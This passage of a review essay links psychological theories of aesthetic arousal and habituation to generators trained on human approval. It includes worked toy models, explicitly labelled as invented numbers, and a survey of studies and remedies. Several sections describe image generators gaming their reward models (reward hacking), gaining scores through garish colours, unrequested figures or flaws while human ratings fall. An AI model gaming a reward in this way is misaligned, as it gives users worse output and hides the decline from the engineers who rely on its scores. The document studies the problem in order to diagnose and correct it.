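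| Paintings from the Art Basel 2016 fair | 2.95 | 2.69 | 2.46 | 48% |

From the least to the most novel set, the average liking ratings were 2.95, 3.38, 3.23 and 3.30. They rise and then show no clear fall, and four averages would be too few to establish a peak anyway. The higher ratings than the art fair paintings are also weaker evidence than they seem, because Elgammal and colleagues had excluded fair paintings with clear figures or obvious brushstrokes, and they concede that people may simply have favoured older styles.

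A better test compared the network with a version that learned the styles but was not penalized for fitting them. Art history students who were shown one image from each found the full network's image more novel 59 per cent of the time and more appealing 60 per cent of the time. A small increase in novelty evidently made the images more appealing, but nobody tested a larger increase.

This network can settle because the paintings it learns from do not change. Once its images pass as art and fit no style, neither pressure changes them further. Elgammal and colleagues mention that new art could be added to the program's memory. If they kept adding the generator's own images as further styles to avoid, each version would have to differ from the ones before, and the output would drift even if no viewer got bored.

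In *Design Inspiration from Generative Networks* (2018), Sbai, Elhoseiny and colleagues applied the idea to fashion. They trained generators on 4,157 photographs of garments, with various penalties for fitting a known shape or texture, and had people rate 800 designs from each of 21 models. They measured novelty as the average distance between a model's designs and the most similar training photographs. They plotted liking against this distance and reported recovering the Wundt curve.

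Their published averages only weakly support an inverted U. A parabola fitted to the 21 models peaks in the middle of the range, but it accounts for about 18 per cent of the variation in liking, and the bend is not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.11). Liking may also fall at high novelty because some images are faulty. An ordinary adversarial network scored highest for novelty and almost lowest for liking, and Sbai and colleagues point out that a large distance from the training photographs can mean a faulty image. A coat with a melted sleeve, for example, is unlike any real coat, but people dislike it because it is malformed. The most popular designs were those closest to the training photographs, which fits a preference for typicality better than an inverted U.

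The same problem affects text. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) notes that text sampled to be improbable is often defective, and that quality falls for both very likely and very unlikely text. A drop in ratings for a generator's strangest output may therefore reflect defects rather than over-arousal.

### A taste that stays fixed

None of these programs learned from people's approval. The five cases below show what the theories predict for generators that do. The numbers in these cases are invented and are not estimates for any real system.

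Take a generator of sunset pictures, each with some level of arousal potential x. Before approval training, its pictures follow a bell curve with mean m and variance v. Engineers then train it to maximise the reward model's score minus a penalty for leaving the original model. The penalty is a weight b times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new output and the old. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, give the known solution to this problem:

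p(x) ∝ p₀(x) · e^(r(x)/b)

Here p₀(x) is how often the original model made pictures at level x, r(x) is the predicted reward, and p(x) is how often the trained model makes them. A smaller b gives the reward more weight.

Suppose people's taste follows the version of Berlyne's curve worked out earlier, with a peak of 0.71 at x = 4.7, and the reward model has learned it exactly. Let m = 3, v = 1 and b = 0.05. After training, the most common picture lies at about x = 4.4, where liking is 0.70, because the penalty keeps it slightly short of the peak. Further training with the same reward leaves it there, so the generator settles if taste is fixed and the reward model has learned it accurately. The pictures also become more alike, with their variance falling from 1 to roughly 0.2.

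In the next case the taste is the same, but people have rated only pictures near x = 3, where more arousal potential is better. The reward model has therefore learned a straight line with slope s. Putting r(x) = sx into the solution leaves the shape of the bell curve unchanged and moves its mean by

s · v / b

The slope of Berlyne's curve at x = 3 is about 0.22, so with b = 0.05 the mean moves by 0.22 × 1 / 0.05 = 4.4 and ends at 7.4. Liking at the mean drops from 0.47 to 0.09. The result depends heavily on the penalty:

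| Penalty weight, b | Mean of the output | Predicted reward at the mean | Actual liking at the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 0.20 | 4.1 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| 0.10 | 5.2 | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| 0.05 | 7.4 | 1.44 | 0.09 |
| 0.04 | 8.5 | 1.68 | −0.23 |

This is over-optimization. At b = 0.05, the reward model predicts twice as much liking as any picture can produce, and the engineers cannot detect this error from the model's score.

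For any given b the output stops somewhere, so the overshoot alone is not escalation. If the engineers collected new ratings at 7.4, the reward model would learn that liking falls as x increases there, and training would bring the output back. If instead they kept the old reward model and treated the trained generator as the new original after each round of training, the output would move another 4.4 every round.

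The harm in this case depends on liking falling once arousal potential passes the peak of the Wundt curve. Martindale's later experiments mostly found that liking only rose or only fell as arousal potential increased. If it only rises, training against a reward model that has learned a straight line produces output that people like even more.

### An audience that adapts

In Dember and Earl's account, the preferred level moves. Suppose people most like pictures a distance d above the level they are used to, and in each round of training they adapt a fraction q of the way to the pictures they see. If the engineers collect new approval data every round and training follows it exactly, the output always stays d above the familiar level. The familiar level and the output therefore both rise by q × d per round.

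If the engineers never update the reward model, the same audience leaves the generator behind. The output stays where people liked it at the start, while the familiar level creeps up toward it. Let liking be 1 − (gap − 1)², where the gap is the distance from the familiar level up to the output. The gap starts at 1 and shrinks by a fifth each round. If the first pictures are at 4.7, the two histories compare as follows:

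| Round | Output, fresh approval | Liking | Output, reward never updated | Liking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7 | 1.00 | 4.7 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.00 | 4.7 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 1.00 | 4.7 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 5.7 | 1.00 | 4.7 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 6.7 | 1.00 | 4.7 | 0.20 |

Real systems may fall between these extremes. If engineers update the reward model every five rounds, liking drops to 0.55 before each update, and the output then jumps by 0.67. With continual updates, the output would have climbed by 1.0 over the same five rounds. Collecting approval less often therefore slows the escalation but also lets people get bored between updates.

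The table leaves out the penalty for moving away from the original model, which can stop the output's rise. Each further step adds more penalty than the last, until the penalty it adds outweighs the extra liking. With these numbers the output stops 2v/b above the original mean, which is 2 units if b = 1 and 40 units if b = 0.05. By then the audience has adapted to the output and liking has fallen to zero. Engineers remove this limit if they measure the penalty from last month's model instead of the original.

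The climb in arousal potential also depends on what people want when they get bored. If they want more of it than before, the generator's output keeps escalating. If they want anything unlike the recent pictures, a generator that has made sunsets redder for a year may win the most approval with a grey one, and its output will wander as the Spirograph agent's did. In Brielmann and Dayan's model, the climb stops at the average that people expect of future experience, unless the generator's output raises that average.

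### Raters who prefer the typical

In the last case, raters like pictures better the more typical they are. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that people who judge language models' answers tend to favour the more likely wording, even when the answers are equally correct. A reward model that estimated these preferences perfectly would keep the bias, and collecting more judgments would not remove it. This differs from the straight line learned from pictures near x = 3, because here the reward model is right about what raters choose.

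Suppose that the reward is a tenth of the logarithm of an output's original probability. With b = 0.05, the solution becomes

p(x) ∝ p₀(x)^(1 + 0.1/0.05) = p₀(x)³

The mean of the sunset pictures stays the same, but their variance falls from 1 to one third. The same rule applies to text. If a model used to begin a story in one of three ways, 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the time, cubing those shares and rescaling them gives 78, 17 and 5 per cent. The most common opening largely displaces the other two, even though no rater objected to them much.

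Programs that stand in for human raters can have the same bias. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* describes research in which language models that seemed biased toward their own writing were instead biased toward any text they could easily predict, whoever had written it. This looks a lot like processing fluency. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026) reports a similar bias toward the typical in automatic measures for pictures.

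The five cases leave different traces in a generator's record:

| Case | Average output | Variety | Reward model's score | People's liking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed taste, learned accurately | Moves nearly to the peak and stops | Falls | Rises, then levels off | Rises, then levels off |
| Fixed taste, learned only from its rising side | Can overshoot the peak | Unchanged | Keeps rising | Can rise, then fall |
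| Adapting audience, fresh approval | Climbs every round | Depends on the training | Stays high | Stays high |
| Adapting audience, reward never updated | Stays put | Unchanged | Stays high | Falls |
| Raters who prefer the typical | Stays put | Falls | Rises | Rises among those raters |

Two of the predictions include falling variety, so a fall in variety cannot show on its own that raters prefer the typical. Where the outputs gather is more informative. They gather around the old average if raters want typical things, and around the peak of the inverted U, which may be far from that average, if raters want a particular level of arousal potential. In both cases where liking falls, the reward model's score does not reveal the decline.

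### Retraining on what people select

A generator can also learn from approval without a reward model. The image service Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, and the user picks one to enlarge. The public dataset JourneyDB collects the enlarged pictures, and other developers can train on them. Ferbach and colleagues worked out what happens when each model learns only from pictures that people selected from the previous model's output.

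They assume that a picture's chance of being selected from a set of candidates is proportional to e^r, where r is its reward. If people choose from a very large number of candidates, each round multiplies every picture's frequency by e^r and rescales the frequencies to sum to 1. Suppose that 10 per cent of a model's pictures show beaches and that their reward is 1 higher than that of the rest. The odds of a beach start at 1 to 9 and grow by a factor of about 2.7 per round, so after five rounds 94 per cent of the pictures show beaches.

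After t rounds, the result is the same as approval training with b = 1/t. Twenty rounds of selection therefore have the same effect as one course of training at b = 0.05, the weight used in the cases above. The weight falls each time another generation of models learns from selected pictures, without any engineer having to choose it. The change is slower when users choose from fewer candidates. If they choose from four, no kind of picture can become more than four times as common in one round.

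Ferbach and colleagues also proved that the average of e^r rises each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance, and that this variance eventually vanishes. The model ends up producing only the best-rewarded kind of picture that it could already make at the start. This loss of variety works against escalation. In the formula s × v / b, a generator whose variance has shrunk from 1 to 0.2 moves only a fifth as far for the same reward. Once people have selected a model down to one kind of sunset, it produces few unusual ones for a bored audience to choose.

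Whether retraining pushes a generator past the peak of the curve depends on how the training images are selected. When people choose the ones they like from actual pictures, the generator moves to the peak of their preference, but a reward model that has learned only the rising side of the curve moves it past the peak. Both kinds of selection already occur. JourneyDB holds pictures that people selected, and the LAION-Aesthetics collections include generated images that a reward model selected.

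To illustrate the theory, Ferbach and colleagues trained a model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In each round they generated 50,000 images, used a reward to select 2,500, and retrained the model on those. When the reward was a classifier's probability that an image showed an aeroplane, aeroplanes came to dominate the output within ten rounds. The classes also became unequal when the reward was the classifier's confidence in any class, because its confidence was higher for some than for others. This second result is more relevant to aesthetic training, where nobody intends to favour a subject but some subjects may be easier to like.

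Mixing in real photographs kept the classes roughly equal, and the reward still rose before levelling off. Ferbach and colleagues also proved that the divergence from the original distribution never exceeds −log(1 − λ(K − 1)), where λ is the number of selected images per original image in the training data and K is the number of candidates users choose from. This holds when λ is below 1/(K − 1). With K = 4 and λ = 0.2, the limit is 0.92. If only the mean of a bell curve with variance 1 moved, it could move by at most 1.35, from 3 to 4.35 on Berlyne's curve.

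The guarantee applies only to mixtures with few selected images, because λ must stay below one third when K is 4. It limits how far the output moves but does not improve the selection. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data failed to protect a model when some selectors deliberately chose badly.

Later work considers selectors with different preferences. In *The Alignment Game*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2025) have the model's owner filter the outputs before the public chooses among them. Depending on how far the two agree, the process collapses onto what both want, settles on a compromise, or lets one side refine what the other allows. They proved that no such process can preserve diversity, give both sides equal influence and make the result independent of the starting point all at once. *Curated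 Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) found that selection by several balanced preferences can preserve diversity, but that diversity fell quickly when one preference dominated.

If some people like busy pictures and others like plain ones, training a generator on their average score could produce moderately busy pictures that neither group likes best. Training on separate scores for each group would let it keep making both kinds.

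The work discussed so far treats people's preferences as fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets them change, but in the opposite direction from Martindale: after each round, users' preferences drift toward what the updated model produces. This is equivalent to the adapting audience with d set to zero. People come to like what they are used to, so nothing pushes the output ahead of their preferences, and the two converge. The experiments in which liking for music rose with repeated listening fit this assumption better than they fit boredom, at least over a few weeks.

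### When escalation would follow

If the training has no mistakes, a generator's output escalates only when its audience adapts and keeps giving fresh approval. Martindale's own conditions make escalation less likely even then.

One of those conditions is exposure. *Computational Curiosity* (Wu, 2015) summarises Berlyne as saying that a thing is less novel the more often and the more recently a person has met it, and the more it resembles other things they have met. A hired rater who sees each picture once cannot tire of it. The rater may tire of a style after several hundred similar pictures in an afternoon, but a break or a new batch of raters largely removes this effect.

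Comparisons hide some of the remaining boredom. If a rater chooses between two sunsets in the same tired style, boredom has reduced the appeal of both equally, so it doesn't affect the choice. Boredom can affect the training only when one picture is fresher than the other, and a generator that has become uniform seldom produces such a pair.

Users who generate pictures every day are more likely to habituate, so escalation is more plausible when developers train on these users' picks than on hired raters' judgments. But heavy users may also ask for something different before they tire, and their new requests can supply the novelty that the generator would otherwise have to add.

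Martindale expected arousal potential to rise fastest when artists work for one another. A general-purpose generator that has to please millions of people is closer to his songwriter filling theatres, while online communities where enthusiasts vote on one another's pictures, like the societies of curious agents, are closer to his poets. If his theory is right, arousal potential should rise sooner in the output of a generator trained on the approval of an enthusiasts' forum than in that of one trained on the approval of a sample of the public. This would be a fair test because both generators could start from the same model.

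Newcomers matter as well. Suppose that after each round a fraction n of the adapting audience leaves, and that the people who replace them are used only to the original level. The climb then stops when newcomers pull the average down as fast as everyone else adapts, at

(1 − n) · q · d / n

above the starting point. With q = 0.2 and d = 1, the limit is 1.8 if a tenth of the audience turns over each round and 9.8 if a fiftieth does. An app that is gaining users quickly should therefore escalate less than one whose users have stayed for years. The limit disappears if newcomers have grown up with the generator's pictures all around them, as Miles and colleagues suppose that teenagers do with hit songs.

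When a reward model judges a generator's output, it replaces the human audience. Unless its developers retrain it, the model gives the millionth sunset the same score as the first. It can lead the generator past the peak of the inverted-U curve, but because it does not habituate, it cannot push the generator toward higher arousal potential as a bored audience would.

Developers can build something like boredom into a generator by rewarding novelty. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a 2025 method called CRPO that rewards novelty and surprise alongside usefulness. The effect depends on how the program measures novelty. If it measures distance from a fixed collection of texts, the output should stop changing where more novelty would reduce usefulness too much. If it measures distance from the generator's own recent output, repeating that output would earn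 a lower score, so the generator has to keep changing what it produces even if every human reader was satisfied.

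## What generators trained on approval have done, 2022 to 2026

Most of the scores that engineers use to train image generators date from 2022 and 2023. Generators trained on them have changed in ways that only partly resemble Martindale's escalation. Some use garish colours, some add people that users didn't request, and others make plainer scenes than before. Text generators have mainly become repetitive.

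### How engineers tune an image generator

Most image generators start from random noise, like the static on an old television, and remove it in steps until they have a picture that matches the prompt. In approval training, the generator makes pictures for many prompts, a reward model scores them, and engineers adjust the generator to make high-scoring pictures more common.

The LAION aesthetic score (2022) depends only on the picture. ImageReward, PickScore and the Human Preference Score (HPS), all from 2023, also take the prompt into account and were trained on people's judgments of pictures.

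These programs predict a general preference, but people often disagree. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that annotators agreed with one another 65.7 per cent of the time on ImageReward's test data and 59.7 per cent on the HPS data. In tests from *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), older reward models picked the same picture as people in 65 to 71 per cent of pairs on average, and the best newer one did so in 75 per cent. Guessing would match people's choices in 50 per cent of pairs, so a generator has many ways to raise its score without making pictures people like more.

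Engineers use two main training methods. In one, they calculate how a small change to each pixel would alter the score, then work backwards to the changes in the generator that would produce those pixels. In the other, the generator makes a group of pictures for the same prompt, and engineers compare each picture's reward R with the rest of the group:

A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

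Training makes pictures with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If four pictures score 21, 22, 22 and 23, their values of A are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. If they score 22.00, 22.01, 22.01 and 22.02, the values of A are the same. Training therefore favors the best picture in a group as strongly when it is barely better than the others as when it is far better, however good the pictures already are. This continues until the penalty for departing from the original model stops it or an engineer ends the training.

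Engineers can check for over-optimization, which machine-learning researchers usually call reward hacking, by tracking a held-out score, one not used in training. They can also ask people to compare pictures made before and after training.

### Stronger colours

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained Janus-Pro to raise HPS. Janus-Pro builds a picture piece by piece instead of from noise. Backgrounds became vivid and colours so saturated that the pictures looked unreal. The LAION aesthetic score rose along with HPS, but the pictures matched their prompts less well, and the held-out PickScore did not rise consistently. Shortly after 1,200 training steps, the scores began to collapse.

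Hong and colleagues also had the language model GPT-4o score the pictures. After HPS training, beauty scores rose for both the small and large versions of Janus-Pro. Realism scores fell from 0.55 to 0.47 for the large version but rose from 0.36 to 0.45 for the small one. The small version may have started out so poor that training improved it despite the garish colours. No people rated these pictures, so the study does not measure how much people disliked them.

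Shen and colleagues report that, among other reward models, HPS favours reddish tones, PickScore purple images and ImageReward overexposed areas. If these biases came only from a human liking for stronger sensations, the three models should favour much the same colours, so at least part of each bias probably comes from the pictures its makers used or from the model itself.

A similar failure can occur without any training. In *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models*, Hwang, Kim and Sung (2025) left the generator FLUX unchanged and adjusted only the random starting noise for each picture. Using animal prompts, they adjusted the noise over 500 rounds to raise the LAION aesthetic score. The score rose, but the held-out HPS and ImageReward scores steadily fell and cartoon-like flaws appeared. Each picture started afresh, so the generator could not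 drift from one picture to the next. The experiment shows that the aesthetic score can be high for bad pictures, and that a search can find them without changing the generator.

Saturation and brightness are psychophysical variables in Berlyne's terms, so these changes are the closest match to rising arousal potential. They also fit the prediction for a reward model that has learned only the rising side of the inverted U. Shen and colleagues say that current reward models learned from limited criteria and from pictures made by outdated generators. Perhaps few of those pictures had too much colour.

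### Higher scores, fewer excellent pictures

To find out whether people liked the trained generators' pictures, Shen and colleagues trained FLUX on HPS with several existing methods. They then had ten trained annotators and three experts evaluate pictures for 500 prompts, with five annotators per prompt, on a four-grade scale from "fail" to "excellent":

| Version of FLUX | HPS | PickScore (held out) | ImageReward (held out) | Rated excellent overall |
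|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.289 | 22.67 | 1.12 | 5.3% |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 22.98 | 1.20 | 3.1% |
| DRaFT | 0.296 | 22.93 | 1.18 | 4.7% |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 22.80 | 1.22 | 3.7% |

Every automatic score in the table rose with training, while the share of pictures rated excellent fell. The fall is small for DRaFT and could be chance, but for ReFL the share fell by two fifths. These figures count only the top grade, so they don't rule out an improvement among mediocre pictures. They show that held-out scores can fail to reveal over-optimization, because PickScore and ImageReward can share the faults of HPS. A fall in a held-out score is therefore better evidence of over-optimization than a rise is of success.

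In *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025), Mao, Chen and colleagues found a similar conflict when they trained the generator Stable Diffusion 3 on PickScore. The score rose from 21.70 to 22.82, but people who compared the results with the original generator's pictures found them lower in quality. The evaluators judged quality, defined as intact objects without distortions, separately from beauty. Pictures from the researchers' improved training method beat the original's on beauty in 72.6 per cent of comparisons, but training on PickScore still tended to lower their quality. As with the piano music that Marin and colleagues studied, the result depends on which question people answer.

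In both studies, the reward model's score rises while people's ratings fall, as predicted if the model learned people's taste only from the rising side of the inverted U. General boredom with generated pictures cannot easily explain the lower ratings, because people rated the trained and untrained generators' pictures in the same study, and boredom would have affected both.

### Unrequested people and plainer scenes

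Training can also change what a picture shows. Liu and colleagues built a reward model from part of an image generator and used it to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They also measured PickScore, which was not used in training. Both scores rose at first, but later PickScore stalled or fell, and the reward model's score levelled off or fluctuated widely. At step 780, pictures sometimes included people when the prompt mentioned none. Pictures also drifted toward anime or illustration when the prompt did not ask for realism.

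Liu and colleagues noticed that their reward model tended to give higher scores to pictures with people in them. In Berlyne's terms, a human figure is mainly an ecological source of arousal, since people matter to other people. It also adds a little complexity to an empty street or hillside. The move toward animation may reduce complexity, because much illustration replaces fine texture with outlines and flat colour. The same training can therefore add to one source of arousal potential while reducing another, so the total is as hard to judge as it was for neoclassical verse.

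The two patterns come from examples of failures. Liu and colleagues do not report how often the figures appeared, and nobody rated the drifted pictures. Some viewers may well have preferred the anime versions. A falling PickScore suggests that the pictures got worse, but PickScore rose for FLUX while people's ratings fell, so it is not a reliable substitute for those ratings.

Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro on programs that check whether a picture contains what the prompt asked for. The generator began making simpler, less varied scenes built around the requested objects, and its scores for beauty and human preference fell. This happened both when the reward came from an object detector and when it came from a model that judges how well the picture matches the words. A tennis racket alone in the middle of a picture is easier to detect than one half hidden behind a player.

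Neither of those rewards measures approval, so this result does not directly test a theory of taste. But reward models trained on human preferences can also push pictures in this direction. Shen and colleagues cite earlier work in which such models gave higher scores to smooth images with little detail. That fits a preference for easily processed pictures better than it fits a growing preference for complexity.

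### Why training goes too far

One reason is that reward models miss obvious defects. With every reward they tried, Hong and colleagues found pictures with warped rackets, duplicated limbs or a human body merged with a bear's head. They then assembled 202 pairs of pictures for the same prompts, one clean and one with such a flaw, and checked which picture each reward model scored higher:

| Reward model | Clean picture higher | Tie | Flawed picture higher |
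|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| LAION aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 |

HPS did no better than chance. The aesthetic score was higher for the flawed picture more often than expected by chance (p ≈ 0.02). These flaws would be a poor test of the inverted U. A man with a bear's head is incongruous, but viewers who asked for a tennis player may dislike the picture because it is a mistake, whatever its arousal potential.

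Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, offer a causal analysis that blames the training target as well as the reward models. Training often tries to reduce a loss of this form:

loss = C − Σ wₖRₖ(x)

Here x is a picture, Rₖ(x) is its score from reward model k, and wₖ is the weight that engineers give that score. C is a single target for all prompts, but pictures for some prompts can score higher than pictures for others. Ba and colleagues made 50 pictures for each of 20 prompts and found that the range of scores differed from prompt to prompt.

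Suppose the best possible picture of a grey pebble scores 0.6 and the best picture of fireworks scores 0.9. If the target is 1, training keeps changing the pebble picture after it is as good as it can be. The only way to raise the score further is to exploit the reward model's mistakes, perhaps by making the pebble bright red. This could explain why generators add unrequested people and strong colours to scenes that don't need them.

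The problem with this formula is that no prompt has its own stopping point. The value of C can't cause this, because changing C from 1 to 100 adds 99 to the loss of every picture without changing how much any edit to a picture raises or lowers the loss.

The experiments support this explanation less well than the argument does. Ba and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on four reward models and counted how often a picture beat the original generator's on all four scores. With one target for all prompts, the best mixture of weights did so for 13.4 per cent of pictures. With separate targets for each prompt, two simple methods reached 13.7 and 10.8 per cent, so separate targets alone made little difference. Their full method reached 17.1 per cent, but it also used a different way of matching pictures to targets and removed the reward models most prone to failure.

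The weaker reward models appear to be part of the cause. The four models predicted human choices in two datasets with accuracy ranging from 60.3 to 88.5 per cent. The lowest figure was for CLIP, which measures how well a picture fits its caption. After 400 steps of training on CLIP alone, the CLIP score had risen by 7.3 per cent, but two scores for human preference had fallen by 2.8 and 4.4 per cent.

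### Remedies and their costs

The standard remedy is to penalize the model for moving away from the original, as in the earlier calculations for sunset pictures. Liu and colleagues found that such constraints make training more stable and delay over-optimization. They can also prevent most of the intended improvement. When Mao and colleagues added the penalty to their training on PickScore, the score reached only 21.84, compared with 22.82 without the penalty.

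Mao and colleagues corrected the reward model during training. They used a more recent generator, Qwen-Image, to make reference pictures. Whenever the generator being trained scored higher on average than the reference pictures, they trained the reward model to score the reference pictures higher and the generator's pictures lower. The generator then had to learn the qualities that distinguished the reference pictures from its own. The result depends largely on the choice of reference pictures. When the reference was a collection of anime, a version of the method moved the generator toward anime.

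Shen and colleagues changed the reward by scoring each picture against two versions of the prompt and subtracting one score from the other. For example, if a picture scores 0.30 with "realistic photo" added to the prompt and 0.26 with "CG render" added, its reward is 0.04. If a red tint adds 0.02 to both scores, the reward is still 0.04, so making everything red does not increase it. This method raised the share of FLUX pictures rated excellent from 5.3 to 29.4 per cent, while the average HPS score stayed at 0.289, so HPS evidently did not measure the large improvement that people saw.

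Hong and colleagues added a second reward, ArtifactReward, for the absence of visible flaws. They developed it with only about 200 example pictures, and it was 80 per cent accurate on pairs of clean and flawed pictures.

Hwang and colleagues kept the starting noise random while they adjusted it. They checked its average and spread, and also how strongly it repeats at each scale. The last check was needed because a chequerboard of 1 and −1 has the same average and spread as proper noise, but FLUX turns such regular patterns into unnatural pictures.

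| Remedy | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for leaving the original model (Mao and colleagues) | Limits the change in the generator | Seven eighths of the gain in PickScore |
| Correcting the reward model with reference pictures (Mao and colleagues) | Beats ordinary PickScore training on quality in 70% of human comparisons | Needs a supply of good reference pictures |
| Subtracting one score from another (Shen and colleagues) | Excellent ratings rise from 5.3% to 29.4% | Developers must choose the desired quality in advance, and pictures follow prompts slightly less well |
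| Adding ArtifactReward to HPS (Hong and colleagues) | GPT-4o's realism score rises from 0.47 to 0.66 in the large Janus-Pro | GPT-4o's beauty score falls from 0.65 to 0.58 |
| Separate targets and fewer weak reward models (Ba and colleagues) | Beats the untrained generator in 76% of human comparisons | Two hours of preparation, about 12% of training time, and steps that take 3% longer |
| Keeping the starting noise random (Hwang and colleagues) | Held-out scores rise with the aesthetic score | About ten minutes of computing for 500 rounds of adjustment |

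Mao and colleagues tested the standard penalty only for comparison with their own method. For each of the other remedies, the researchers who proposed it also ran the tests. The human comparisons are more convincing than the automatic scores, but most compare one generator's pictures with another's at a single time, so they cannot show whether people would still prefer the improved pictures after seeing thousands of them.

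### Text that becomes more alike

Research on text has concentrated on variety. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies that link approval training to less varied output. In one, Jiang and colleagues found that more than 70 language models produced similar output, which they attributed to training on human feedback. In another, Kirk and colleagues found that such training helped models handle new kinds of request better than training on example answers did, but substantially reduced the variety of their output.

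If raters prefer the typical, as predicted, that would explain both the loss of variety within a model and the similarity between models. Suppose two models begin stories in the same three ways, one in the proportions 50, 30 and 20 per cent and the other 40, 35 and 25. Two stories, one from each model, have the same opening about 36 per cent of the time. If approval training cubes and rescales the proportions, as in the earlier example, they match about 47 per cent of the time, even though neither model has learned from the other.

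This sameness can also affect people who write with a model's help. Lai and colleagues cite an experiment by Meincke and colleagues in which 94 per cent of toy designs made with AI assistance overlapped in concept, while none of the designs by people working alone did. In another experiment, networks of AI models only were creative at first but lost variety over the rounds, while networks that mixed people and models stayed varied.

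Zhang and colleagues recovered some of the lost variety without retraining. They had a model write several possible answers and how likely each one is, instead of a single answer. The typical answer is then only one item on the list, but the model has to write more for each request. This result suggests that approval training leaves unusual answers available but makes a model much less likely to give them unprompted.

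Approval training is not the only cause of sameness. Lai and colleagues cite evidence that models lose rare kinds of output when they learn repeatedly from generated text, and that models can grow more alike just by exchanging messages, without further training. To tell these causes apart, researchers need to compare the same model before and after approval training.

### Users who notice repetition

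Moltbook is a social network where people set up and guide AI agents that post and comment on their behalf. Lai and colleagues collected 13.5 million posts and comments that 181,585 agents wrote between January and June 2026, then focused on 30,076 agents that posted regularly.

The researchers used a program that represents texts with similar meanings as similar lists of numbers. They measured how far apart an agent's texts were within each week and how far they were from the most similar texts by other agents. Over the weeks, individual agents' texts became less varied, and different agents' texts became slightly more alike. The agents' writing also moved a little further from a sample of people's writing on Reddit, so writing can become more typical of one group while becoming less typical of another.

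Some agents remained varied and distinctive. To find out why, Lai and colleagues interviewed 11 users, some with unusually novel agents and some with more typical ones, and surveyed 53 users of distinctive agents. The users of novel agents valued novelty for its own sake. They gave their agents broad and personal material and changed it when the output became narrow or repetitive. Users of the more typical agents also noticed repetition but cared less about avoiding it. How often users intervened did not by itself distinguish the two groups, so the material they supplied seems to have mattered more.

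Of these studies, this one has the closest thing to an audience that tires of AI output. The users followed their agents over time, and some reacted to repetition much as Martindale's poets and readers would. But they did so by introducing new subjects, which need not be more complex or intense than the old ones. A user whose agent keeps writing about consciousness might give it some notes on gardening. That is closer to the wandering output of the agent that draws Spirograph patterns than to escalation.

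The evidence has limits. Lai and colleagues chose the agents by how novel their output already was, so the study cannot show whether the users' habits caused the novelty. All 11 people interviewed were men, and most worked in technology. The measures of distance between texts cannot show whether prose has become plainer or more ornate. Moltbook does not retrain its agents on their users' approval, so this narrowing is a different process from the ones in the five predicted cases.

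### Which predictions fit

The findings fall into three main directions, and only the changes in colour and the added figures move toward higher arousal potential:

| Finding | Direction | Closest predicted case |
|---|---|---|
| Saturated colours after training on HPS | Stronger psychophysical effect | Fixed taste, learned only from its rising side |
| Unrequested human figures | More apparent complexity and more meaning | Fixed taste, learned only from its rising side |
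| Drift toward animation | Unclear, possibly less fine detail | Either of the cases above and below |
| Smooth pictures with little detail | Greater typicality | Raters who prefer the typical |
| Simple scenes built around an object | Greater typicality and less variety | None, since the reward was not for approval |
| Similar text from many language models | Greater typicality and less variety | Raters who prefer the typical |
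| Narrowing output on Moltbook | Less variety | None, since no approval training took place |

It is hard to tell whether a reward model has accurately learned a fixed taste, because a generator that will later go past the peak looks the same at first. If Liu and colleagues had stopped training while both scores were rising, their results would have fitted this case. The improved version of FLUX, which people rated much higher, also fits it so far, but nobody has shown that further training would leave it where it is.

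Neither of the cases with an adapting audience has direct support. None of these studies followed the same audience through repeated exposure and repeated retraining, which escalation by habituation requires. Mao and colleagues updated their reward model during training, but they used reference pictures rather than responses from viewers, who could get bored. The Moltbook users stayed with their agents and noticed when the output grew stale, but their reactions never became training data.
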